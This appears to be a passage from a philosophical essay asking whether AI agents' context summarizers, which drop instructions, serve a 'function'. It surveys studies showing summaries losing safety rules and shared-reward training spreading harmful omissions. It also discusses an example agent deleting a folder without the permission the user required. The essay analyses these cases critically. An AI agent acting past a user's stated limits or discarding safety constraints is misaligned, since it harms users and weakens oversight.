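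In a later paper, Garson adds that the members of a population must affect one another through their use of a common resource. Two mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition. It excludes the rocks, because a hard rock takes nothing that a soft rock needs, though Garson needed several attempts to find it. The older account has a similar problem with an imaginary machine that happens to copy smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones.

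Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* discusses whether Garson's change is needed, given that Millikan's derived functions already cover traits that form during a lifetime. Garson grants that Millikan's account gives similar results but objects that it is unnecessarily roundabout. More relevant here, he accepts that on his own account functions can conflict. The brain's reward system evolved to make people pursue things like food and sex, but in someone addicted to cocaine it may also have acquired the function of pursuing the drug. A trait can therefore have a function and still harm the person who has it.

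### Functions from a part in a system

Cummins sets aside the question of why a thing exists and asks how a system manages to do what it does. A factory's assembly line can build a product because each worker on it can perform some simpler task. A worker may also whistle or tell jokes, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain how the line builds the product. The definition is therefore relative to an explanation:

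*F is a function of X in a system S, relative to an explanation of something S can do, if and only if X can do F and the explanation is a good one that relies partly on this.*

Whether an effect counts as a function depends on what is being explained. An explanation of how blood circulates relies on the heart's ability to pump, not on the noise it makes. But in an explanation of how a mother calms her baby, the sound of her heart does have a function, and Cummins agrees that calling the heart a "noise-maker" would not be odd in that context.

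He has a second version for activities. A cook's stirring may have the function of keeping a sauce from sticking, and a different function in another recipe or at a later stage of the same one. Leaving something out of a summary is also an activity, so its function would likewise depend on which of the agent's abilities one wanted to explain.

This account does not depend on an effect's history. In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder (1994) defend the account for use in biology and stress that it does not appeal to any purpose, past or present. It can therefore assign a function to a useful by-product, and Millikan elsewhere classes biologically useful spandrels as functions in Cummins's sense.

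The usual objection to Cummins's account is that it counts too many effects as functions. Millikan's example is the water cycle, where the account gives clouds the function of making rain, although clouds have no purpose. Cummins himself raises the harder case of "circulatory noise", the combined sound made by all the parts of the circulatory system. The heart's thumping helps explain this noise, so it might seem to have a function after all.

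Cummins replies that talk of functions is more appropriate in some cases than in others. It is most useful when many simple abilities, organized in a complex way, add up to a very different and more sophisticated one. Small noises that add up to a larger noise fit that description poorly, so calling the heart's thumping a function is strained. Cummins admits that there is no sharp line.

That concession is open to abuse. In the web shop example, losing the instruction to ask before deleting contributed to the agent's ability to delete a folder without permission, so one could call that contribution the loss's function. A serious case would have to start from an ability worth explaining, such as working for days with a limited context window, and show that omissions of this kind contribute to it.

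### Functions from design and use

With artifacts it is natural to ask what people meant them to do. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, reviews the main proposals. The simplest is this:

*F is a function of X if and only if someone designs, makes or uses X with the intention that it do F.*

A natural heart has no designer, so neither its pumping nor its sound is a function in this sense. In a mechanical heart, pumping is a function and the noise usually is not. But if a doctor listens to the noise to check that the device is working, the noise gains a function from that use. Cummins similarly allows that a stone can have the function of sharpening knives if someone regularly uses it that way.

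The intention account works well for things that are new or useless. The first zipper had the function of fastening clothes, and would have had it even if it had jammed. Amulets against the evil eye have the function of protecting people, though none has ever done so.

But some artifacts also seem to have functions that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity even if nobody in the group has thought of this. To account for such cases, Beth Preston has argued since 1998 that something is a function of an artifact if and only if it is either a selected effect or a causal-role function of that artifact. The totem pole's effect on the group can meet either condition, but the protection an amulet is supposed to provide doesn't meet either one.

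Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas also treat intentions as central, but they require more than wanting an effect. Roughly, F is a function of X if and only if people have a plan for using X that depends on X doing F, and have good reason to believe that X can do F. Artiga combines intention with history, and counts an effect as a paradigm case of a function only if people intend it and earlier things of the same type were reproduced partly because they had it.

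Artiga objects that a purely historical account cannot give a function to the first zipper, which had no predecessors. Millikan's concept of derived functions can answer this objection. She holds that intentions themselves have functions, which match what a person intends, so the first zipper can derive its function from its inventor's intention. A new summarizer could likewise derive its function from its developer's intention.

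### Why a function brings a standard

A can opener that cannot open cans is still a can opener, and a diseased heart that can no longer pump is still supposed to pump. Millikan considers this the most important fact an account of function has to explain. Calling something defective means that it fails to meet a standard, so the standard cannot come from what the thing can do now.

What things of a certain kind usually do can't determine their function, either. Most mating displays may fail to attract a mate, but attracting one is still their function.

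On the selected-effects account, including Garson's version, the standard for whether something works comes from the past. What earlier hearts did determines a heart's function, even if its present condition prevents it from performing that function. The intention account also provides a standard, because the maker's intention still applies when the product fails to work.

Cummins's account has more trouble with malfunction, since it requires that a thing be able to perform its function. In his sense, a heart that can no longer pump has lost its function rather than failed at it. He notes in a footnote that one can say a device's function is to prevent accidents even though it is incapable of doing so, but in that case the standard comes from the designer's intention. Some philosophers argue that an account like his can allow for malfunction in another way, but that is not part of his definition.

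An effect can be neither a function nor a malfunction, as with the thumping of the heart. So even if De Brigard is right that ordinary misremembering is not a malfunction, the errors could still be side effects of a memory that is working well. Similarly, a summarizer may be working exactly as its developer expects when it drops a rule, and the loss may still serve no purpose.

### The summarizer, its tendencies and a single omission

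"Does the loss have a function?" can be a question about three different things:

- **The summarizer:** the model together with its instructions.
- **A tendency:** a regular pattern in what the summarizer leaves out, such as the frequent loss of instructions that Salle and colleagues found.
- **A single omission:** the loss of one item from one summary, such as the rule about asking before deleting.

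Even if the summarizer's function is to let the agent keep working, its tendency to drop instructions may still be a side effect, like the thumping of the heart. For that tendency to have a function on the selected-effects account, it would have to be part of the reason the summarizer survived instead of others. On Cummins's account, a good explanation of how the agent keeps working would have to rely on the loss of instructions in particular, not just on the shorter text.

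On the intention account, leaving out instructions is a function of the summarizer only if someone wants them left out. A developer who asks for a short summary does not necessarily want that, and Salle and colleagues used a prompt with an explicit instruction to preserve constraints.

A second gap lies between the function of a tendency and the benefit of a single omission. Suppose that dropping old test results has a function because it frees space for more useful text. Buller formulates the selected-effects account in terms of individual instances of a trait, so each omission of old test results could share that function. A given omission may still do no good, since the agent may need that result in its next step.

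The omission also has to be of the kind that brings the benefit. Dropping the user's rule about deletion saved space, as dropping old test results does, but the two are different kinds of information. Only a description as broad as "leaving things out" covers both omissions, and the benefit of dropping old test results is not evidence that dropping everything else is beneficial.

Even a well-established function might not explain a particular case. Garson, following Sober, holds that natural selection can explain why stripes are common among zebras but not why a particular zebra has them, which depends on what it inherited and how it developed. Other philosophers, including Bence Nanay, disagree. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, argues that Nanay's criticism does not address Sober's actual position. If Sober is right, a history of selection for dropping some kind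 of detail would not explain why one summary lost one rule. The explanation would lie in that session, perhaps in how the user phrased the rule or what surrounded it.

Millikan's derived functions are not an exception, even though they pass from a device to its products. If the summarizer's function is to let the agent carry on with the user's task as the user asked, then each summary has that function too, but some features of a summary may not serve it. The three-line summary in the example contained an instruction to delete a folder and left out the user's wish to be asked first. That omission was part of the summary's failure to perform its derived function.

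### Which differences matter for summarizers

The accidental double and the rolling rocks test the definitions, but for summarizers it matters more whether present usefulness is enough to make an effect a function. If a developer removes old test results from an agent's context and finds that the agent performs better, Cummins can say that leaving them out has a function. A selected-effects theorist would also ask whether this benefit is why the summarizer leaves them out, or why anyone kept a summarizer that does.

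Intentions can give an effect a function much faster than selection can. A developer who tells a summarizer to "omit old test results" gives that omission a function before it has helped anybody. The instruction doesn't give a function to anything else the summarizer drops while following it.

The choice of account also affects the fourth premise of the adaptive argument, which holds that the harm caused by a summarizer's losses shaped those losses. A causal-role function cannot support this premise, because a thing can have one whatever its origin. A selected-effects function can support it if the selection was sensitive to the harm as well as the benefit. A design function can too, if the developer knew what harm the losses would cause and considered it when writing the instructions.

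## Do the omissions of a prompted summarizer have a function?

The most common summarizer is a general language model with a written instruction. Nobody has trained the model specifically for compaction, so any function its omissions have must come from another source. The developer may have intended the omissions, or engineers may have arrived at the instruction by trial and error and kept it because it produced them. They may also come from the model's earlier training on human writing and on people's ratings of its answers.

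### What developers ask for

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, used a very short instruction: "compress to N tokens, keep every safety rule and procedural command verbatim". It names two things to keep but nothing that may be dropped. They fill that gap by sorting the contents of an agent's memory into five kinds according to how much loss each can tolerate.

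| Kind of item | Example | Tolerable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Never prescribe a drug that the patient must not take | None |
| Procedure | Run the tests before merging | Rewording, if the command still does the same thing |
| Belief | The server has an encrypted interface | Rewording that stays close in meaning |
| Preference | Indent by two spaces | Summarizing or merging with others |
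| Past event | Reorganized the login code yesterday | Complete removal |

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) contains two more instructions. The first is to write a summary of about a paragraph that "captures what you'll need" to answer later questions without the original. The second comes from a program called a compactor, which gives the model four memory slots. The model is instructed to behave like a person with limited working memory and, once the slots are full, to "accept that the rest will be lost".

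### Did anyone intend the loss?

The forgetting in Wang and colleagues' compactor has a design function. They wanted simulated students who forget, because an AI tutor that practises on students with perfect recall will expect too much of real ones. A compactor that kept every detail would not have served that purpose.

Developers who write ordinary compaction prompts want a short text and accept that something will be missing from it. They also intend some of the omissions. A developer who asks for half the length intends the summarizer to leave things out, and she would probably agree to omit yesterday's reorganization of the login code. But if she has also written that every safety rule must stay, she does not intend the summarizer to drop one.

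Many omissions fall between these cases. In the web shop example, the summary omitted the rule that Swiss invoices round to five centimes, and a typical prompt would not have specified whether to keep it. Anthropic's default instruction is to include anything helpful, which leaves the decision to the model. A developer who uses that instruction intends the summarizer to drop whatever will not help, but whether the rounding rule will help depends on work the agent has not done yet.

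### Trial and error over prompts

An omission that nobody intended could still gain a function if engineers kept a prompt because of it. Suppose an engineer tries two wordings and keeps the second because the agent completes more tasks with it. She doesn't know that the second wording works better because it leads the summarizer to drop old test results that would distract the agent. On Garson's account, dropping old test results now has a function, since it explains why she kept the second wording instead of the first.

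Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, give two examples that help decide when a thing has acquired a new function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy because children played with it and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds to make it a better one. WD-40 was made to drive water out of machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the maker seems not to have changed the basic formula to suit them, and Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still just a water displacer.

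By this test, the model in a prompted summarizer resembles WD-40, because engineers use it for compaction without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The prompt may be more like Play-Doh if engineers have revised it based on how well the agent performed. The test is stricter than Cummins's view, on which regular use can be enough to give something a function.

Even when engineers have carefully reworked a prompt, only the effects that made them prefer it have a function. The loss of constraints would therefore have a function only if it were part of the reason they chose that wording.

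If a summary omits the instruction to ask before deleting, the agent does not stop to ask, so it may finish sooner. An engineer who counted only finished tasks might then choose a wording for the summarizer's prompt because the resulting summaries omit such instructions, without realizing that this was the reason. The omission would have a selected-effects function, and it would still harm the user.

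Experience could equally lead engineers to reduce the loss. For example, a developer might add a line about safety rules to the prompt after an agent has broken one. Published prompts seldom show which of these histories produced them. Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested only one wording, so their results cannot show why anyone would choose it over another.

### Does training give a language model functions?

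A model goes through two main stages of training before anyone asks it to compact a history. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly human writing. Developers then usually refine it with human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rank higher. The human writing used in pretraining includes many summaries whose writers left things out for good reasons. A model that learned their habits might also have inherited the functions of those habits.

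Philosophers disagree about whether training can give a model functions. They ask mainly because, on some theories, an internal state can represent the world only if it has the function of doing so.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. It retains patterns of weights that reduce prediction error, and a pattern's function is its role in reducing that error. They acknowledge that training differs from evolution because it moves the weights towards lower error, while mutations are random. They think this does not matter, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

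They add that predicting words can require a model to keep track of other things. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better if it represented some physics. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. A separate program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, so it was evidently using a record of the board to predict the next move.

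Training also differs from evolution in that it adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among many. This matters because the selected-effects account requires alternatives that lost out. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that these alternatives might be the model's other possible outputs. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a successful response becomes more likely, and its rivals become less likely as a result. If we think of each probability as the share of a population that gives that response, the process looks much like natural selection. The competing outputs could include different summaries of the same text.

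In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) take a narrower view of which functions training can give a model. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it may perform by doing so. Some of these concern the world, such as making true statements. They argue that human feedback can give a model a function of this kind because raters who rank answers for truthfulness compare them with the facts.

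*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) draws a similar contrast. Pretraining rewards probable continuations even if they are false or incoherent, whereas training on human feedback tends to select against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that either pretraining or human feedback gives a model's internal states a function that concerns the world. A model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words refer to nothing, so prediction alone is not enough. He argues that human feedback is a relatively marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if this smaller adjustment gave the states such a function when pretraining is responsible for most of what makes these models impressive.

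Play-Doh shows that a small change can be enough. Adding colours to a wallpaper cleaner did not alter it much, but the manufacturer did it to make a better toy. It matters why a change lasted, not how much of the finished product it accounts for. Coelho Mollo and Millière have the stronger argument on this point, but the wider dispute continues. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, maintains that their problem remains unsolved.

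### From the model's functions to its omissions

Even the most generous of these views would give a defender of summarizers only a small part of the argument they need. Suppose that human feedback gave a model the function of writing summaries that people rate highly. Leaving out incidental detail might be part of that function, if raters preferred summaries that did so. But a rater who reads a summary without checking it against the original will not notice that a rule is missing. Such ratings cannot select against the loss of the rule, and they favour it only if they reward something that goes with it, such as brevity. The rater also does not have to finish somebody else's work using only the summary, as an agent may have to.

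Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a prompt can itself give a model a temporary function. They argue this mainly for prompts that contain worked examples, and are more tentative about bare instructions like the ones above. If they are right about those too, a model told to keep every safety rule has that temporary function, so their view doesn't help to defend the loss of those rules.

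Grindrod's positive proposal comes closer to what the defender needs. According to Millikan's theory of language, people keep using a word because it serves both speakers and hearers. Grindrod argues that a model can reproduce words for reasons that trace back to this history of use, and that the words are then meaningful even if the model has no mental states. By the same reasoning, a sentence in a summary could inherit the function of informing its reader.

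A habit of omission could be passed on, even though an omission is not a word that someone has copied. People who take minutes often leave out rules that everyone at the meeting knows, which saves their readers time. If a model learned this habit from minutes and applied it to an agent's history, the omission of a familiar rule might have inherited the function of saving time. This is a conjecture about how models come to drop constraints, but it is probably the best case for inheritance. It would still be a poor defence of the omission. Leaving a rule out of minutes does little harm because readers remember it or can ask a colleague, but an agent that continues from a summary no longer has the rule in its context.

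### Do models and people forget the same things?

A bolder version of the argument from inheritance is that models may have learned to forget as people do, because people wrote most of the text that models learn from. If so, the benefits that explain human forgetting might also help explain forgetting in models. Wang and colleagues directly tested whether models forget as people do.

They gave ten memory tasks to 50 people in the United States and to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants repeated strings of digits, judged whether they had already seen a word, retold stories and answered questions about maps they could no longer see. The models did the tasks in four conditions:

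- with a plain description of the task;
- with an instruction to simulate a human participant;
- with a further reminder that people have limited memory and make mistakes;
- as a compactor, which fills its four slots and then answers from those alone.

To compare the scores, Wang and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift one set of scores to turn it into the other:

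*W*₁ = ∫ |*F*ₕ(*t*) − *F*ₘ(*t*)| d*t*

Here *F*ₕ(*t*) is the share of people who score *t* or less, and *F*ₘ(*t*) is the share of a model's runs that do. They scaled the scores to each task's range and then defined human-likeness as 1 − *W*₁, so identical distributions score 1.

With the plain description, most models hardly forgot anything. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while all nine models repeated 20. When instructed to simulate a person, eight of the nine still averaged 20. The reminder about limited memory strongly affected a few models but had little or no effect on most.

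The compactor often brought models' scores much closer to human ones. With it, Llama 3.3 70B averaged seven digits, and its human-likeness on that task rose from 0.32 to 0.93. But GPT-5.4 still recalled 19 digits, and Claude Opus 4.6 recalled all 20. The prompt allowed one to three items in each of four slots, or twelve digits at most, so these two models must have put more in the slots than it allowed. Wang and colleagues had designed the compactor to forget, so remembering this much was a malfunction.

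Similar scores also came from different kinds of errors. When people got a string of digits wrong, 55% of their answers had the right length. For models with the reminder about limited memory, the figure was 87%, because they tended to reproduce the whole string with one or two digits changed. The compactor tended to cut the string short, giving 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1. After a wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71.2% of the time for people, 56.1% for models with the reminder and 94.1% for the compactor.

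The compactor's prompt probably explains its errors, without any appeal to human memory. The prompt included instructions to form small groups of digits "starting from the beginning" and to drop the rest once the slots were full. A model that follows these instructions will keep the start of the string and lose the end.

Another result counts against the idea that models have learned a general habit of human forgetting from text. When Wang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 five participants' complete answers from a memory task, it became more human-like on that task, but records from a different memory task barely helped. If the model had learned how human memory fails in general, we might expect examples from one task to make it more human-like on the other.

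There is some likeness to human memory. In a further experiment, 100 people read versions of short biographies and answered questions from memory. The best simulated reader, Llama 3 8B with the compactor, agreed with them about which of two documents was easier to remember in just under 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Strings of digits also differ from the history of a coding project, where both people and models can fall back on the gist. But the summarizers in deployed agents have ordinary prompts, and when Wang and colleagues tried an ordinary summarizing prompt on two models, the results were less human-like overall than the compactor's.

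The mismatch removes the main reason to suspect inheritance. Even a closer match would not have proved it, because two processes can produce the same errors for different reasons. Texts also record what people wrote, often with notes or books in front of them, and only indirectly what they forgot.

### When the instruction is to keep the rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues had four models shorten 20 configuration files from public code repositories and told them to keep every safety rule word for word. Developers use these files to give agents standing instructions. The researchers also tested their own method, TypeCompact, which labels the rules in advance and copies them unchanged. The table gives the share of safety rules that survived one round of compaction.

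| Method | Cut to 50% | Cut to 25% | Cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52% | 26% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48% | 29% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 26% | 17% |
| TypeCompact | 100% | 95% | 80% |

When Sonnet repeatedly compacted its own output, the share of surviving rules fell from 53% after one round to 10% after five. Zerhoudi and colleagues call this the "Compaction Cliff".

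The instruction to protect the rules seems to have had very little effect. In a related test on 50 files, which ignored the meaning of the text, keeping the first half of each file saved 50% of the rules, and keeping the last half saved 58%.

The figures are less certain than the table suggests. In discussing the study's limits, Zerhoudi and colleagues give a lower range, 19 to 42%, for what the models preserved at half length. They also truncated any summary that ran over the limit before scoring it, so a rule near the end of an overlong summary counted as lost. Many agents keep their standing instructions outside the text they compact, so the experiment is better evidence of how well a summarizer follows its prompt than of how often deployed agents lose such rules. Newer models may follow their prompts better.

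On the design account, these losses are failures. The developer asked for a shorter text that kept every safety rule, and the summarizer delivered at most a shorter text. This holds even for rules that disappeared because a summary was too long, since the length was part of the instruction.

The developer can't justify the losses by the need for a shorter text either, because TypeCompact kept all the rules at half length. TypeCompact copies the same items that the scoring treats as rules, so its perfect score is no surprise, but it does show that the rules fit. The 53% after one round is better evidence of malfunction than the more striking 10% after five, because halving a text five times leaves about 3% of the original, and a summarizer with so little space might have to drop some rules.

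De Brigard's defence of ordinary misremembering does not work for the summarizer, because the defence relies on doubt about what memory is for. That doubt is possible because nobody wrote a specification for memory, whereas the developer wrote one for the summarizer that calls for verbatim text.

Houkes and Vermaas require good reason to believe that an artifact can do its job, which leaves one case where a summarizer that loses a rule does not malfunction. A developer who knows these results may no longer have good reason to expect a prompt to make these models preserve every rule. If so, preserving every rule was never the summarizer's function. The developer has chosen the wrong tool, and losing rules is no more useful than before.

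A defender could instead use Cummins's account to argue that the losses help the agent, whatever the developer wanted. The experiments offer some support for leaving things out. Three models attempted 115 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. Agents succeeded 28.6% of the time with the full policy document and 37.7% of the time with TypeCompact's slightly shorter version, with most of the gain in the smallest model. In a similar test for an airline, agents did better with the full document, though the difference could be due to chance.

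But TypeCompact kept the rules and cut other material. When a summarizer did lose rules, the loss didn't help the agent. In 200 medical scenarios, Sonnet's summaries preserved 81% of the safety warnings, and agents relying on them correctly decided whether to proceed 92.5% of the time. TypeCompact preserved 95.5% of the warnings, and agents using its summaries decided correctly 97% of the time.

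## Does training on task success select for what a summarizer leaves out?

An omission caused by a prompt has a selected-effects function only if someone kept the prompt because of that omission. Reinforcement learning could give omissions such a function without anyone noticing them. Developers have an agent attempt thousands of tasks, writing summaries as it goes. They then adjust its weights to make what it did in successful attempts more likely. If agents succeed more often when their summaries leave out old test results, training will make that omission more common because it helped.

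The reward usually depends only on whether the agent completed the task, and one attempt can contain hundreds of actions and several summaries. Each summary leaves out many things. Some of those omissions may have helped, while others made no difference or did harm.

### How the reward reaches a summary

In July 2026, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, described how they trained two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, to summarize their own work on software tasks. The method is now part of the training of a much larger model, GLM-5.2. One attempt at a task, called a run, goes as follows:

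1. The agent works until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context window remain.
2. The program tells the model to summarize the history under nine headings, which include errors, pending tasks and "all user messages and explicit asks".
3. The agent continues from its standing instructions, the summary and its last two steps. The program does not carry over the user's original request, so the agent knows it only through the summary.
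4. The agent can compact its history up to three times. The summaries cut the run into segments of work with a summary between them, and each summary counts as a segment too.
5. At the end, the program checks the result and gives the run a single reward, which all the segments share.
6. Training makes the tokens in every segment more likely if the run went better than expected, and less likely if it went worse.

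The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward from the current context. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is called the advantage. In its simplest form:

*A* = *R* − *V*(*x*)

Here *R* is the reward and *V*(*x*) is the critic's prediction in context *x*. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the critic predicts 0.6 just before the agent writes a summary. If the run succeeds, the advantage is 0.4, and the words of that summary become more likely in similar contexts. If the run fails, the advantage is −0.6, and they become less likely.

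Li and colleagues also give earlier segments less credit by multiplying each token's advantage by (γλ)^*N*, where *N* is the number of trained tokens in later segments and γλ is slightly less than 1. If γλ were 0.9999, a summary with 10,000 such tokens after it would keep about 37% of its credit. Without this correction, training would treat each segment as if the task had ended there. Removing it lowered GLM-4.5-Air's score on a standard set of programming tasks from 66.4% to 63.0%. The correction depends only on how far a summary is from the end of the run, so it doesn't account for what the summary contributed.

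Training can make an omission more likely even though the omission has no token of its own to reward. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so if training makes the model more likely to end a list after two instructions, it makes the model less likely to add a third.

Li and colleagues gave no separate reward for good summaries, because a hand-designed measure might miss details that the agent will need. They had already found that with GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent, its score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5% depending on which model wrote its summaries.

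### Exempting the summaries from training

To test whether training the summaries themselves helps, Li and colleagues trained a second version of each model. Its agents also compacted their histories during training, but the researchers left the summary tokens out of the updates. This version could learn to work from summaries, but it got no training signal for how it wrote them.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved on the first attempt, averaged over three evaluations with compaction on. Li and colleagues used 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks.

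| Model | Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | None of this kind | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| | Summaries exempt | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| | Summaries included | 56.0 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None of this kind | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| | Summaries exempt | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| | Summaries included | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the improvement came from training the agent's actions other than summarizing. Training the summaries as well added 1.5 and 1.9 points, or three to four tasks out of 200, which is not much more than the variation between evaluations. On Terminal-Bench, the models whose summaries were excluded from training did about as well as they had before training, and including the summaries added 7.8 and 4.5 points. Together, the results are good evidence that a shared reward can improve summaries.

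The summaries also changed in length. When training included them, GLM-4.5-Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed. When training exempted them, they became shorter.

The shrinking summaries are clearly a by-product of training. No reward applied to them, but the same weights produce the agent's actions and its summaries, so training on the actions changed the summaries too. The model whose summaries were exempt from reward also came to write less reasoning per turn, so it may have become terser in general. Whatever the summaries lost as they shrank, training did not select those losses for their effects.

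After training in which the reward did not act on the summaries, the model solved more tasks on SWE-bench Verified than before, and its summaries left more out. This result alone could wrongly suggest that the omissions helped. When the reward did act on the summaries, they grew longer and the model solved even more tasks.

Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Their model's summaries averaged 3.52, against 3.30 for those of a model trained without compaction. The largest increase, from 3.67 to 4.00, was for preserving the task's requirements and constraints. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, because the estimated difference is uncertain (0.02 to 0.42 points) and the comparison was not with the model whose summaries were exempt.

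In one example, the model trained without compaction wrote a summary that described an old database failure as the current state of the tests, although a later test had succeeded. The agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed and failed the task.

### Why Composer's summaries are short

Cursor trains its coding model Composer in a similar way, giving the final reward to every token in a run, including the summaries. In March 2026, Cassano and Rush reported in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that Composer's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. Composer's prompt contains little more than "Please summarize the conversation". They compared it with a summarizer that used a carefully written prompt, thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve. That summarizer's summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens.

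On Cursor's internal coding tasks, the shorter summaries halved the error that compaction caused, whether the agent compacted its history at 80,000 or 40,000 tokens.

This does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' finding that training made summaries longer, because the two comparisons are different. Li and colleagues followed the same model throughout training, while Cassano and Rush compared a trained summarizer with a prompted one. Cassano and Rush do not give the length of Composer's summaries before training, so those summaries may have started at 500 tokens and grown.

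Composer's summaries may also have less to cover than those in Li and colleagues' setup, which had to include the user's request and any plan made before the last two steps. Cursor's program passes on the agent's plan and remaining tasks alongside the summary. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the prompt for Composer 2 also includes the user's past messages. If these remain after a compaction, the summary does not have to repeat them.

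The rewards differ too. Li and colleagues rewarded only correct results, whereas Cursor also subtracts a penalty for effort when it trains Composer 2:

*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)]

Here *x* is a weighted total that includes the agent's thinking and tool tokens, the length of its final message and its number of turns, while *k* and *q* set the curve's shape. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty is 2 points for the first three units of *x*, another 2 for the next five, and another 2 for the next seven. The same extra effort therefore adds more to the penalty on an easy task than late in a long one.

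Cursor does not list summary tokens among the things it penalizes. But Li and colleagues' summaries became shorter even though no penalty applied to them directly, and the same could have happened to Composer's summaries if the version that Cassano and Rush tested was trained with Cursor's penalty. Cursor reports no experiment that would settle this.

A short summary can be precise. In one test, Composer had to get the video game *Doom* running on a simulated processor and reduced more than 100,000 tokens of history to about 1,000. The summary included the simulator's system-call numbers, the compiler options that had fixed a crash, and the address where the program had last stopped. Someone who remembered only the gist of the work would have lost these details.

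Composer's results suggest that the longer summaries contained some information that was not worth keeping. They don't show that leaving it out caused the improvement, because Cassano and Rush compared summarizers that differed in both training and prompt. The trained summarizer may have done better because of what it included.

### Omissions that success carries along

Cassano and Rush explain that the shared reward makes the summaries in good runs more likely, while "poor summaries that lost critical information are downweighted". That is a reasonable expectation for whole summaries, but the effect on a single omission is less clear.

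Suppose the web shop agent's summary leaves out both a long list of database queries and the rule about asking before deleting. The agent repairs the export and the tests pass. Training now makes both omissions more likely, although only the first could have helped with the repair. In Sober's terms, this is selection *of* the second omission but not selection *for* it.

One run has only a small effect, however, and Li and colleagues used about 11,000 to train GLM-4.5-Air. If dropping the rule makes no difference to success, the summarizer will drop it in failed runs as well as successful ones. Training will make the omission more likely after some runs and less likely after others, and these changes should roughly cancel out over many runs. So with enough varied examples, even a shared reward can separate a helpful omission from an irrelevant one. Chance will have more influence on whether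 the summarizer learns to drop instructions that appear in only a few runs.

The changes don't cancel out if the irrelevant omission usually accompanies a helpful one. Suppose half of a model's summaries are short and half are long. The short ones leave out old logs, which raises the agent's chance of success from 40% to 60%. The rule about deletion is missing from 80% of the short summaries and 20% of the long ones, but including it doesn't affect the test results. If training raises the share of short summaries from 50% to 70%, the share of all summaries that lack the rule rises from 50% to 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

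Losing the rule has become more common even though it never helped. Training could in principle later favour short summaries that keep the rule, but only if keeping it improved the agent's results. A harmful omission can spread in the same way if the benefit that comes with it outweighs the harm, or if the reward does not measure the harm.

*MaxIM* (2026) also finds the shared reward too imprecise, warning of "extreme credit assignment failures" when a summarizer has to learn from a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task. It adds a reward at each step, based on a separate network's assessment of how much useful information the summary preserves. That network has access to extra context.

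*FoldAct* (2025) describes how training can make summaries worse. If a summary omits something critical, the agent does badly and the reward falls. The resulting update can damage the model further, making its next summaries even worse. To prevent this, *FoldAct* calculates the training updates for summaries and actions separately, and rewards summaries for keeping information that led to success. A shared reward therefore does not always eliminate poor summaries, although Cassano and Rush's explanation might suggest that it does.

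The agent also adapts during training, which makes the remaining omissions harder to interpret. *ReSum* (2025) also gives every segment the same reward, partly to teach agents to reason well from a shortened history. For instance, an agent might learn to reread its files after every compaction. A summary that omits their contents would then do less harm, but only because the agent had learned to make up for the omission.

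*T1* (2026) reports an extreme case from one training campaign, where the length requested for summaries did not fit the space available and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The program fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, but the campaign kept producing runs and rewards. *T1* points out that a model in this situation may use its capacity to learn to cope with losses of information that the developers could have avoided.

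### Judging a summary by the behaviour that follows

Another way to assess a summary is to compare what the agent does after reading it with what it would have done with the original history. In November 2026, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, turned this comparison into a training signal, which they call behaviour distortion:

*D*(*m*) = E[ Σ KL( π(· | *h̃*, *s*) ‖ π(· | *h*, *s*) ) ]

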